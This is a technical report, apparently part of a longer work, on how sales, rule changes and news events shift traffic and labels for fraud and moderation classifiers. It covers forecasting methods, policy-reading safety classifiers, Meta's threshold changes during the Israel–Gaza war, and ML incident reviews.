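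So the inputs to a fraud check change on predictable dates, but knowing the type of day helped only a little. When Lucas and colleagues added it to a fraud classifier, the area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across thresholds, rose from 0.199 to 0.204 on average, although it fell in two of the five test weeks. They did not study sales promotions.

Promotions can also create new kinds of fraud. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 315 reported cases from the second half of 2024 at Meituan, a large Chinese shopping platform. In some, organisers recruited ordinary customers to buy discounted oil, milk or beer within the per-account limit, then resold the goods. In others, dealers got friends and relatives to place orders that earned the dealer cashback. Many of the people involved also shopped normally, which made them hard to spot.

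Meituan ran more than 300 promotions in six months, and 52% of them lasted less than three days. Its existing fraud models used 239 statistics for each customer, such as how much they had bought in the past 7, 14 and 30 days. Li and colleagues consider such statistics fragile, because a new promotion changes how much people buy and fraudsters adapt to it. Their detector looks for groups of customers who buy the same product on the same day and share, for example, a delivery contact or a promotion link. In the reported cases, they identified stockpiling by comparing a group's purchases with those of normal customers in the same promotion, not with purchases in an ordinary week. The detector reached 93% precision, but Li and colleagues do not report separate error rates for sale days and ordinary days.

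It is unclear even whether fraud rises or falls during a sale. The credit agency TransUnion compares suspected online shopping fraud from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday with the rest of the year. In 2023, such fraud was 12% higher in the US (TransUnion, *Suspected Digital Shopping Fraud in the U.S. Up 12% During Cyber Five*). The average number of attempts per day was 117% higher in the UK (TransUnion, *Suspected Fraudulent E-commerce Transactions 117% Higher in the UK During the Holidays*) but 50% lower worldwide (Security Magazine, *Suspected digital shopping fraud up 12% during Cyber Five holiday*). In 2024, the worldwide number was 5.9% lower (copy of that year's release from Proven ROI).

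These figures are a poor measure of fraud. TransUnion's *Digital holiday fraud in 2023* explains that "suspected" attempts include payments that its clients' systems refused because they looked fraudulent. A check that wrongly refuses more payments during a sale would therefore raise the count, and the count would leave out fraud that every system missed. The figures also change after publication. The 2023 release put the suspected share of worldwide transactions over that long weekend at 3.6%, while TransUnion (2024) gives 6.0% for the same period.

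SEON warns in an article on eCommerceNews Australia that shops without good methods risk losing genuine customers, but it sells anti-fraud software and so has an interest in saying this. None of these sources compares a fraud check's false positive and false negative rates on sale days with those on ordinary days, and none covers message moderation during a sale.

### Which findings carry over

Ordinary days are poor reference data for a sale, and this finding is the most likely to apply to a fraud or abuse check. The honest customers whose payments pass through a fraud check are the same sort of people whose clicks changed so much on Taobao, so a false positive rate from an ordinary week may be wrong on the sale day. Honest traffic from an earlier sale should give a better estimate.

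Fraud may change more from one sale to the next than ordinary shopping does, because fraudsters try to get around whatever stopped them before, while shoppers have no reason to hide from a purchase model. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes this adaptation from seasonal changes in genuine customers' behaviour. It also identifies a third source of change. When a shop updates its login check, different fraudsters reach the payment check. A shop that tightens its login check just before a sale could make last year's fraud data less useful for the payment check.

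The marketplace's errors also differed from Taobao's in size and direction. Taobao's model predicted too few purchases because buyers became more common. On the marketplace's sale day, harm was rarer and the classifier's scores were too high. A correction like COTTI's, which can only raise predictions, would increase that error.

Late labels are likely to be a bigger problem for fraud checks than for Alibaba. Lucas and colleagues left a week between their training and test data because investigators need about that long to confirm which payments were fraudulent. Alibaba got around the delay by waiting for ten hours of unlabelled data, but this is riskier for a fraud check because fraudsters can strike in the first few hours of the sale.

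## How much of a coming shift can be forecast

A fraud team that cannot wait for ten hours of sale data has to prepare with what it knows beforehand. That may include the date of the shift, the volume of traffic, the mix of inputs, and how inputs relate to correct labels.

These play different roles in the harm rate. Let N be the number of messages on the day, and let m(x) be 1 if the check lets message x through and 0 if it blocks it. The expected number of harmful messages that reach users is

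N × Σₓ P(x) P(harmful | x) m(x).

N is the volume, P(x) is the mix, and P(harmful | x) is the relation. The date only determines when the team has to be ready. The harm rate is the number of harmful items divided by N, so volume doesn't affect it unless there are more flags than reviewers can handle. A team could therefore forecast the volume exactly and still not know the harm rate.

Knowing the mix does not settle the relation either. In many real applications, as *Learning under Concept Drift* notes, both change together.

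### Forecasting the volume

Most research on promotions is about volume, because shops need to know how much to stock. Many retailers start from a baseline, the sales they would expect without a promotion, and multiply it by the uplift from an earlier promotion. If a coffee normally sold 200 packs a week and sold 600 in its last promotion, the uplift is 3. If the baseline has since risen to 220, the forecast for the next promotion is 660. To keep the baseline current, retailers often use exponential smoothing, which moves it part of the way towards the latest sales without a promotion:

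new baseline = (1 − a) × old baseline + a × latest sales,

where a is between 0 and 1.

The last promotion may have had a bigger discount or fallen in a holiday week. A regression on many past promotions can separate these effects. A simple version is

ln N = ln B + β ln(p/p₀) + γD + δH + ε.

Here B is the baseline and p/p₀ is the sale price as a share of the usual price. D is 1 if the product has a prominent display, H is 1 on a holiday, and ε is random error. Because the equation is in logarithms, each effect multiplies the baseline.

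The marketplace could use the same equation to forecast messages. Suppose the baseline is a million messages a day, and the team has estimated β = −2.5, γ = 0.4 and δ = 0.3 from past sales. The coming sale offers 30% off, has a front-page display and falls on a holiday. The discount multiplies traffic by 0.7^(−2.5) = 2.44, the display by e^0.4 = 1.49, and the holiday by e^0.3 = 1.35. Together they give a forecast of 4.9 million messages a day.

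If ε has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25, a 90% prediction interval runs from e^(−1.645 × 0.25) to e^(1.645 × 0.25) times the forecast of 4.9 million, or from 3.3 to 7.4 million. The interval should be wider than this because the team has only estimated the coefficients. The forecast is a median, and the mean is e^(0.25²/2) times as large, or 5.1 million.

Promotions affect other weeks too. Customers who stock up on coffee in a sale buy less afterwards, so forecasters include the previous weeks' prices and promotions in the regression. A help chatbot may instead be busier than usual after a promotion, as customers ask about late parcels and returns.

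Some of the extra sales also replace sales of other products. If a shop sells 200 more packs of one coffee during a promotion but 80 fewer packs of other brands, it gains only 120 sales. A team that forecasts each product separately and adds up the uplifts will overestimate the total traffic.

A shop that has held only four big sales cannot estimate all these effects for every product. It can pool products, for example by assuming that a discount has the same relative effect on every coffee while each coffee keeps its own baseline. Pooling gives more data for each coefficient but biases the forecasts if the products respond differently.

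### How accurate are volume forecasts?

In *Forecasting retailer product sales in the presence of structural change*, Huang, Fildes and Soopramanien compared these methods on 1,831 products from US stores, in 28 categories such as beer, coffee and shampoo. They fitted each model to 160 weeks of data, forecast the next one to eight weeks, and repeated this 18 times, moving forward two weeks each time. They gave the models the future prices and promotions, since a retailer knows its own plans.

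The table gives the average error in units sold per week.

| Method | Promoted weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline plus the last promotion's extra sales | 119.3 | 8.8 |
| Regression on the product's own prices and promotions | 64.8 | 8.5 |
| Regression that adds competing products | 62.6 | 8.5 |
| The same, averaged over ten estimation periods | 62.2 | 8.4 |

The regressions cut the error in promoted weeks by nearly half and hardly changed it in other weeks. Adding variables for competing products helped a little more. The store's data offered hundreds of these, so the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks most coefficients to zero and keeps only the most useful variables.

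Even the best of these forecasts was off by over seven times as many units in promoted weeks as in other weeks. The gap was much smaller in percentage terms (46% against 39%) because promoted products sell more, but a team staffing a review queue needs to know the absolute number. These figures are for single products in single stores, but total traffic to a website should be easier to forecast because errors on individual products partly cancel out.

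Huang and colleagues also examined whether prices and promotions keep the same effect over time. They tested for a change at about 150 points in each product's history and counted only those with a p-value below 0.001. They found at least one change in more than 99% of cases. If the test's assumptions hold, chance alone should produce one for at most about 15% of products.

Correcting for these changes was much harder than finding them. Averaging forecasts from ten estimation periods reduced the error in promoted weeks only from 62.6 to 62.2, and on 1,605 products from other stores the error rose from 55.0 to 55.4. Adding the model's average recent error to its forecasts raised the error in promoted weeks to 64.6. Recent errors came mostly from ordinary fluctuations, which can hide a lasting change. This is discouraging for fraud teams, because fraud labels take longer to arrive than sales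 figures, which shops have within days.

Many companies adjust forecasts by hand. Lancaster Centre of Forecasting's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions* reports that people adjust up to 90% of forecasts in some industries, mainly because of promotions. The Centre's *Black Friday, Cyber Monday and Christmas sales* reports that experts improve forecasts, but inconsistently. One possible reason is that they have too much information. *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, by Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, points out that much of the information from other departments has no known predictive value and may distract forecasters from the average uplift. The marketplace's team would probably do better to start from the average of its past sales and write down a reason for any departure from it.

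### Newer forecasting models

In their review *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2022) conclude that models that use promotions and other causes as inputs beat simple benchmarks, but find the evidence on machine learning inadequate. Some stronger evidence has appeared since. Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, can forecast a new series without being trained on it. Users supply past values along with past and future promotions and holidays, and the model infers from the history how these affect sales. It returns 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, which give prediction intervals directly.

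*Chronos-2* (2025) introduced a forecasting model and tested it on 100 tasks. Using related data helped most in the 42 tasks that included known events and other outside variables. In one example, the model forecast weekly sales for one quarter at Rossmann, a European drugstore chain. The forecast was almost flat and very uncertain without the promotion and holiday dates, but followed the actual rises and falls when they were included. The researchers chose this example because it showed the largest gain of any retail task, so the usual benefit is smaller.

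*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of that report, also describes a test in which the model was given a promotion that never ended, unlike anything in the product's history. The model forecast high sales and widened its interval considerably. A wider interval is right for an unfamiliar event, but nobody ran the promotion, so we can't check whether the interval was wide enough. The model had the best-calibrated intervals in 23 of 24 comparisons with rival models, but these are averages over whole benchmarks and could hide poor intervals on the few days that matter most to a fraud team.

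### Forecasting the mix

A team can forecast each kind of traffic separately and then work out the shares. If the marketplace expects 2.5 million messages about late parcels and 2.4 million about everything else, late parcels will make up about half of the total.

A bad forecast of the mix of traffic does little harm if the classifier's error rates are similar on every kind of traffic. A change in those error rates is a bigger danger. For instance, customers might start pasting discount codes that the classifier has never seen into their messages about parcels, and a count of messages by topic would not show this.

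Data from a similar past sale, like the data Alibaba used, show the mix of inputs in more detail than a list of topics does. They also include labels, which give some information about how inputs relate to labels.

### Forecasting the relation between inputs and labels

Most methods for handling concept drift give recent data more weight or retrain on them, so they are always a step behind. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *DDG-DA*, try to predict the next step. Their method gives each past example a weight, so that the weighted past resembles the period to come. It learns how to choose the weights from earlier periods whose outcomes are already known:

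1. Divide the past into overlapping tasks. In an experiment on share prices, each task consisted of two years of training data and the month that followed.
2. Within each task, measure how closely each short stretch of training data resembles a series of recent periods. These similarities show how the data have been moving.
3. Use a model with parameters Θ to turn the similarities into a weight for every training example.
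4. Fit a linear regression to the weighted examples and test it on the month that followed.
5. Adjust Θ to reduce the squared error in that month, added up over all the past tasks.

The regression in step 4 is linear because its coefficients then have an exact formula:

φ = (XᵀQX)⁻¹XᵀQy,

where X holds the inputs, y the labels, and Q the weights on its diagonal. This lets the researchers calculate how a small change in the weights would affect next month's error, and so improve Θ by gradient descent. To prepare for a new month, they keep Θ fixed, weight the latest two years of data, and train the real forecasting model on the result.

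They tested the method on Chinese share prices, the electricity use of 370 customers, and sunlight measurements for solar power.

| Task and measure | Retraining with equal weights | Best rival method | DDG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.118 | 0.127 | 0.131 |
| Electricity, normalised absolute error (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Sunlight, mean absolute error (lower is better) | 21.8 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

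DDG-DA's weights reduced the error of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, by about 14% on both electricity and sunlight compared with equal weights. The choice of forecasting model could matter more than the weights. On electricity, a neural network with equal weights had an error of 0.135, compared with 0.162 for LightGBM with DDG-DA.

Li and colleagues assume that the mix of inputs barely changes between the weighted past data and the next period, but a sale changes it a great deal. In their experiments, they also updated the weights only every 20 trading days for shares and every week for the other tasks, so a one-day sale could begin and end between updates.

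DDG-DA can handle a sudden change if something similar has happened before. In early 2016, as Chinese share prices crashed, it gave more weight to earlier periods of falling prices. But its memory covers only one or two years, so it would include at most one or two examples of an annual sale.

A first-ever event defeats the method because it can only reweight examples it already has. For an input x, the weighted past gives the share of harmful labels as

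Σ qᵢyᵢ / Σ qᵢ,

where the sums run over past examples with that input, qᵢ is the weight, and yᵢ is 1 if the label is harmful and 0 otherwise. If every past label is 0, the result is 0 whatever the weights. When a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, for instance, no weighting of its old records will produce a rejected request from day 20. If the input itself is new, there is nothing to weight at all.

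DDG-DA needs a pattern to learn, even when the inputs are familiar. Li and colleagues created four artificial datasets in which the relation between inputs and labels changed suddenly and at random. On these datasets, it did not perform well or consistently compared with the other methods.

### Does a known date solve the problem?

| Source of information | Date | Volume | Mix of inputs | Relation to correct labels |
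|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions calendar | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uplift methods, regression and Chronos-2 | Needed as an input | Yes | Only with a forecast for each kind of traffic | No |
| Data from a similar past sale | Needed as an input | No | Roughly | Roughly, if behaviour has not changed |
| DDG-DA | No | No | Assumes little change | Yes, if the past contains a similar period |
| Text of a new rule | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the cases it clearly covers |

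When a shift has a known date, a company can largely solve the staffing problem by forecasting the traffic, hiring reviewers and looking up what happened last year. The marketplace's interval of 3.3 to 7.4 million messages is wide, but if the classifier's error rates hold and scammers send their usual 10,000 messages, the classifier will flag between 75,000 and 157,000 messages. The team can read 30,000 a day, so it needs more reviewers or automatic blocking even at the low end.

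But the number of flags also depends on the false positive rate. If that rate rises from 2% to 3%, the 4.9 million messages in the central forecast would produce 156,000 flags, about as many as the top of the interval would at 2%. The team would have to be ready for high message volume and a higher false positive rate at the same time.

The harm rate is even less certain. In each row below, the volume forecast of 4.9 million is exactly right, and the system blocks every flagged message automatically.

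| What scammers do | Harmful messages | Share missed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 10,000 | 5% | 0.01% |
| Send more, in step with traffic | 49,000 | 5% | 0.05% |
| Send more and use a new script | 49,000 | 30% | 0.30% |

The marketplace's limit is 0.1%, so it passes easily in the first case and fails badly in the third.

A better reply is that the team could forecast the error rates themselves from earlier sales. This is possible in principle, but few companies will have enough sales to learn from. Suppose the marketplace measured false positive rates of 2.4%, 3.0% and 3.6% in its last three sales. The mean is 3.0% and the standard deviation s is 0.6 percentage points. If the rates follow a normal distribution, a 90% prediction interval for the next sale is

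3.0 ± 2.92 × s × √(1 + 1/3),

or about 1% to 5%. The factor 2.92 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for having estimated s from only three values. At 4.9 million messages, the number of false flags could be anywhere from about 49,000 to 245,000. Ten past sales with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between 1.8% and 4.2%.

This calculation also treats the next sale as a draw from the same distribution as past sales. That may be reasonable for false positives but is much less safe for missed scams, because scammers adapt between sales.

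The company knows the wording of a rule change in advance, so its moderators can relabel old examples before the rule takes effect. The company cannot yet know how users will respond, or how moderators will decide cases that the wording leaves open.

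## Rule changes and news events

Traffic takes hours or days to change, but a rule can change from one minute to the next. If a marketplace's new policy takes effect at 9:00, the same message may meet the rules at 8:59 and break them at 9:01. This is concept shift caused by the company's own decision. News events are harder to prepare for because they can change the traffic, the facts and the rules in the same week.

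### A perfect score under an old rule

Suppose the marketplace bans messages that ask buyers to pay outside the site and messages that contain phone numbers. Its classifier gets all 100 labelled test messages right. The company then rewrites the rules to also ban requests to move the conversation to another app, where scammers prefer to work, but to let sellers give a phone number to buyers collecting furniture.

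| Type of message | Number | Old rules | New rules | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about goods or delivery | 70 | Allowed | Allowed | Lets through |
| Request to pay outside the site | 15 | Banned | Banned | Blocks |
| Request to move to another app | 10 | Allowed | Banned | Lets through |
| Phone number for collecting furniture | 5 | Banned | Allowed | Blocks |

Under the new rules, the classifier misses 10 of the 25 banned messages, a false negative rate of 40%. It also blocks 5 of the 75 allowed ones, a false positive rate of 6.7%. Its overall error rate rises from zero to 15%. It still blocks 20 of every 100 messages, so a monitor that tracks only the inputs or the blocked share would show no change.

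With two possible labels, the new error rate is

e′ = e + c(1 − 2e_c),

where e is the old error rate, c is the share of messages whose label changes, and e_c is the classifier's old error rate on those messages. The formula holds because the classifier is now wrong wherever it used to be right on them, and right wherever it used to be wrong. Rule changes often affect borderline messages, on which classifiers already make more mistakes. If e_c had been 20%, changing 15% of the labels would have added 9 percentage points of error instead of 15.

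Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, measured the effect of a rule change using real posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Moderators sorted 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women into four risk levels. A policy revision with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A fine-tuned model's average precision across the four levels fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its average recall (the share of each level's posts that it found) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%.

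### Relabelling and versioning

Lu and colleagues' solution keeps the labels outside the model. Their system compares each new post with a library of 40,000 past cases and gives it the most common label among the closest matches. When the policy changes, the team edits the labels in the library, not the model. Precision then fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The comparison favors this method, because the library received the new labels and the fine-tuned model apparently did not. The team also avoids only the retraining and still has to relabel cases, about 8,000 of them if the changed posts were spread evenly.

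A team can avoid much of the relabelling by recording facts about each item instead of verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models record facts such as whether an image showed a real weapon or a medical setting. A short program then used these facts to decide whether the image broke a given policy. Only the program has to change when the policy does. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, though people who judged the images independently matched the final labels only about 90% of the time. The approach fails when a new rule depends on something that nobody recorded. For example, if the marketplace had recorded which messages contained phone numbers but not why, someone would have to read those messages again.

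Some cases will be unclear under the new wording, and it is better to find them before the rule takes effect. In *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning, and an automated labeller applies both versions to the same posts. People then read only the posts that received different labels and reword the policy to settle them. The marketplace could do this with its draft rules the week before they take effect.

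Test results also need a record of the rules behind them, including the exact text, when it took effect and which users it covered. For example, in 2025 OpenAI tested new classifiers on messages it had published with labels in 2022. Its report on the classifiers, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), mentions that the company adapted one policy for this test to account for later changes. Without that note, a reader might assume that all the scores referred to the current rules.

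### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns the rules indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so a rule change means collecting new examples and retraining. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that take a written policy as input along with the message, reason about how the policy applies, and then give a verdict. The operator changes the rules by editing the policy text. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI uses a similar internal tool to update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

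This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power. To reduce this, OpenAI often runs a small, fast classifier first and sends only the messages it picks out to the larger model. When the rules change, the first classifier may miss new violations. If the marketplace's first classifier had been trained only to pick out payment requests, it might never pass on a request to move to another app, even if the larger model could apply the new ban correctly. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

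In OpenAI's own test, each model had to judge a message under several policies at once and scored only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and GPT-5 with reasoning 43.2%. The test measures how well the models apply a policy but not whether they change their verdict when the policy changes.

Song and colleagues tested models on pairs of policies, with the same image acceptable under one and not under the other. A model got credit only when it judged the image correctly under both policies. The table compares this score with F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall.

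| Model | F1 | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same F1, but GuardReasoner hardly ever changed its verdict correctly. The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of this kind. On policies outside its training, its F1 was 67.0, below Gemini's 74.2, but it got both verdicts right more often than Gemini did. Newer general models have since replaced the ones in this test.

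Repealing a rule can also cause errors. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the rule a message had broken from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety model, switched in only 36%. If a company relaxed a rule, such a model could keep enforcing the old one.

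Long policies with exceptions are harder still. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked them to identify exactly which rules each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level had about 29, including exceptions and extra conditions, and the hardest level had a similar structure but used invented terms.

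| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

This test is strict, because a conversation broke about six rules on average and a single mistake counted as failure. A marketplace that only needs to decide whether to block a message would see better results. Still, the jump from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that asking about one rule at a time and supplying its exceptions is a practical fix. This requires about 29 questions per conversation instead of one.

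Other results look more favourable. In *AdaGuard* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached an F1 of 90.5 across all tasks, and a general model, Gemma 4, reached 88.8 on policies that varied from case to case. Such averages can stay high if a model's general sense of what is harmful matches most of the policies. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), adding detail to the policy changed few of two models' flagging decisions. The short version may already have been clear enough, or the models may have been relying on what they had learned in training.

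Training can reduce this reliance. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model, CoPE, on the same texts under contradictory policies, so that it could do well only by reading the policy. CoPE reached an F1 of 91% on hate speech but only 73% on harassment. The method needs rules on which people agree closely. Zentropi, the company behind the model, has an interest in the result.

A marketplace that uses such a classifier can skip retraining after a rule change but still needs the relabelled test set. The most informative messages are those whose verdict should change and similar ones whose verdict should not.

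### Meta after 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages. Israel responded with a military campaign in Gaza. Violent and graphic posts surged on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta, which owns both platforms, changed its thresholds and its rules. Much of what outsiders know about these changes comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts and can overrule them.

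Meta lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and graphic content, so that they removed posts with less evidence of a violation. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision says this applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, but gives no figures. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta cut the thresholds from 80% to 40% across the region. When violent content kept coming from the Palestinian territories, Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%. Some Muslim employees protested internally.

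If the scores were well calibrated, an 80% threshold was right if one wrongful removal was four times as bad as one missed violation, and a 25% threshold was right if a missed violation was three times as bad as a wrongful removal. Moving from 80% to 25% was therefore a large change in priorities, and Meta told the Board that it had put safety first. The lower thresholds caught violations that the classifiers would otherwise have missed when there were too few human reviewers.

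The cut can also be justified statistically if the war caused label shift, meaning that violations became more common but neither violating nor harmless posts changed in appearance. Suppose that violations rose from 1% to 5% of posts. A score of 0.4 would then mean a 78% chance of a violation, so a threshold of 40% would strike almost the same balance as 80% had in peacetime. But a war also changes what harmless posts look like. People who report or condemn an atrocity use the same words and pictures as people who celebrate it, so the scores of harmless posts rise as well, and a lower threshold removes many more of them. Neither the Board's decisions nor Meta's reply gives the error rates that would show which effect was larger.

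The rule on hostage footage changed separately, in stages.

| Date in 2023 | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Banned footage of the moment of attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned it |
| 13 October | Announced that it would remove posts that clearly identified hostages, whatever their purpose |
| About 20 October | Allowed hostage footage behind a warning screen, but only from accounts on its "cross-check" list, which get extra human review |
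| 16 November | Extended this to all accounts, for new posts only |
| 5 December | Announced the change publicly |

People's reasons for sharing the footage changed before the rule did. Within the first week, families were posting videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the Israeli government began showing footage to journalists around 16 October. The case before the Board concerned a video of a woman begging her kidnappers for her life. A user posted it about a week after the attack and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had put the video in a bank of banned footage, and its systems automatically removed every copy they found.

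This kind of matching system can compare videos but not the reasons people posted them. Between 20 October and 16 November, the correct decision on the same video also depended on who posted it, and after that on the date of the post. A test set for this period would need the account type, date and caption as well as the video.

The Board agreed with the original ban, accepting that hostages needed protection from public exposure and that further videos, even of executions, might have followed. It also considered a staged change reasonable in principle, because Meta could test the effects on a smaller scale first. But it found that Meta had been too slow to extend the exception and to tell the public, and that starting with a list of favoured accounts was unfair. The Board could not tell whether Meta was following its crisis protocol or improvising. In an earlier case, it had asked Meta to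 announce how long such exceptions would last.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision is about a video from the second week of November showing injured and apparently dead people, including children, after a strike at or near a hospital in Gaza. A classifier removed it from Instagram for graphic content. The user appealed, and the system rejected the appeal automatically because the classifier's confidence was high. When the Board took up the case, Meta concluded that the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen.

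The Oversight Board suggested in its summary that the lower threshold may have contributed to this error. That is less certain because the confidence score was high, and Meta might have removed the video under the old threshold too. Meta's clearer fault was using a classifier's score to decide an appeal against a classifier's decision, which gives little protection against the classifier's mistakes. The Board's *Multiple Case Decision*, on three other posts about the war, describes automated tools also closing appeals without human review when users wanted Meta to remove a post.

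When Meta's systems removed a copy of a banned video, the company withheld the "strikes" that can lead to a suspended account, to limit the harm from wrongful removals. The Board welcomed this but considered it insufficient because Meta still removed the posts. It held that safety concerns did not justify erring towards removal when a graphic post raised awareness of possible war crimes.

Nobody outside Meta has a good estimate of how many posts it wrongly removed. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of what it considered censorship, from over 60 countries, but notes that the cases are not necessarily representative. Complaints alone are not enough to calculate an error rate or to separate the effect of the thresholds from that of the rules.

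Meta had described the change as temporary but had not restored the thresholds by 11 December, two months after the attack. The Board published its decisions on 19 December. Meta welcomed the ruling in *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) and said it would give no further updates because the Board had made no formal recommendations.

Two later progress reports describe improvements in staffing. Meta (2024) reports that after the attack it added moderation resources for Hebrew and directed Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers. Meta (2025) describes a system, launched in November 2024, that recognises Arabic dialects and sends posts to moderators likely to understand them. The system is meant to cope better with surges. Neither report mentions the thresholds, partly because both respond to an older review of Meta's conduct in May 2021, so they do not show when, or whether, the thresholds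 went back up.

### When news changes the facts

News can make an answer wrong even when no rules change. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. When the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested popular chatbots in the following weeks, some still named Francis as the pope. A test written in March would have marked that answer as correct. Journalists at 22 broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 answers, and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%. These figures cover news questions in general, not just breaking news.

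Web search gives chatbots newer information, but in the first hours of a story much of what they find may be rumour. In August 2025, the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. A test that rewards chatbots for always answering would score that fall as an improvement. During a breaking story, "this is not yet confirmed" may be the correct answer, so the answer key needs to record when each answer was correct.

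In early 2020, COVID-19 caused an unscheduled shift in hospital data. Many US hospitals use software from the company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched its alert off because COVID-19 patients were setting off too many spurious warnings. This also removed whatever protection the correct warnings had given. Wong and colleagues later compared 24 US hospitals before and after the pandemic began. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of this increase was probably justified, because hospitals had postponed planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But staff have limited time to respond to alerts, and the alert counts don't show how many were useful.

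### Scheduled and unscheduled news

| | Election | Sudden attack or disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Final text ready weeks ahead | General crisis rules, with details to add |
| Test data | Past elections, relabelled under the current rules | Past crises, with posts that report or condemn violence |
| Staff | Extra shifts on known dates | Reserve reviewers for each language |
| Thresholds | Tested before the date | Limits on emergency changes agreed in advance |
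| End of special measures | Fixed date | Automatic expiry unless someone renews them |

A team can prepare for an election before it knows the result. A post that announces a candidate's victory may break a rule against premature claims at 22:00 and be true at 23:30. The team can label the same test posts once for each possible result, then switch to the matching labels when officials declare the winner. The team still needs a crisis plan, because an attack or a scandal can happen in the same week.

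A company can't label the posts from an unscheduled event in advance, but it can decide beforehand who may lower a removal threshold, how far, and for how long. It can also plan to measure mistaken removals from the first day. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen removals and found 60 mistakes, the company could estimate that 20% of its removals were wrong, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Reviewers could also sample posts that scored between the old and new thresholds to estimate how many more violations the lower threshold was catching. The company could use both estimates to decide each week whether to keep the lower threshold.

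## What incident reports show about causes and discovery

The cases so far began with a known event and followed the errors it caused. Engineers usually see the bad outputs first and have to work out the cause. The largest published reviews of incidents mostly attribute them to software, though people often suspect a change in the data. Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, describes models that failed because they were receiving different data, even though the code hadn't changed and no dashboard showed a problem. If such cases are typical, a safety team should look at the traffic first.

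A software fault is an error in code, configuration or hardware that changes what a system does with an input. It unintentionally changes the model version m in a check's scope, whereas a data shift changes the traffic P or the rules v. Some writers do not separate the two. An article from the IEEE Computer Society lists "data failures" among the most frequent problems, but its examples are schema changes that break a model's inputs, features that arrive late, and outages in upstream systems. All of these can happen while customers and scammers behave as before.

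### Outages at Google

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed a decade of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. The paper classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it arose because the pipeline is distributed across many machines that have to work together. Of 96 failures, 60 were not specific to machine learning.

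*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives slightly different figures from the same review, with 30% of the outages "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The usual causes were badly tested releases, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. Even if data shifts had caused every machine-learning outage, they would have accounted for well under half of the total.

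The review covers a pipeline that trains continuously on new data and so may adapt to gradual shifts that would damage a fixed classifier. The recorded root cause can also hide a shift. McGlohon explains that when such a pipeline breaks, it may stop delivering new models, and predictions slowly get worse. Reviewers would record a software failure, although the errors came from applying an old model to new data.

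### Incidents at Microsoft

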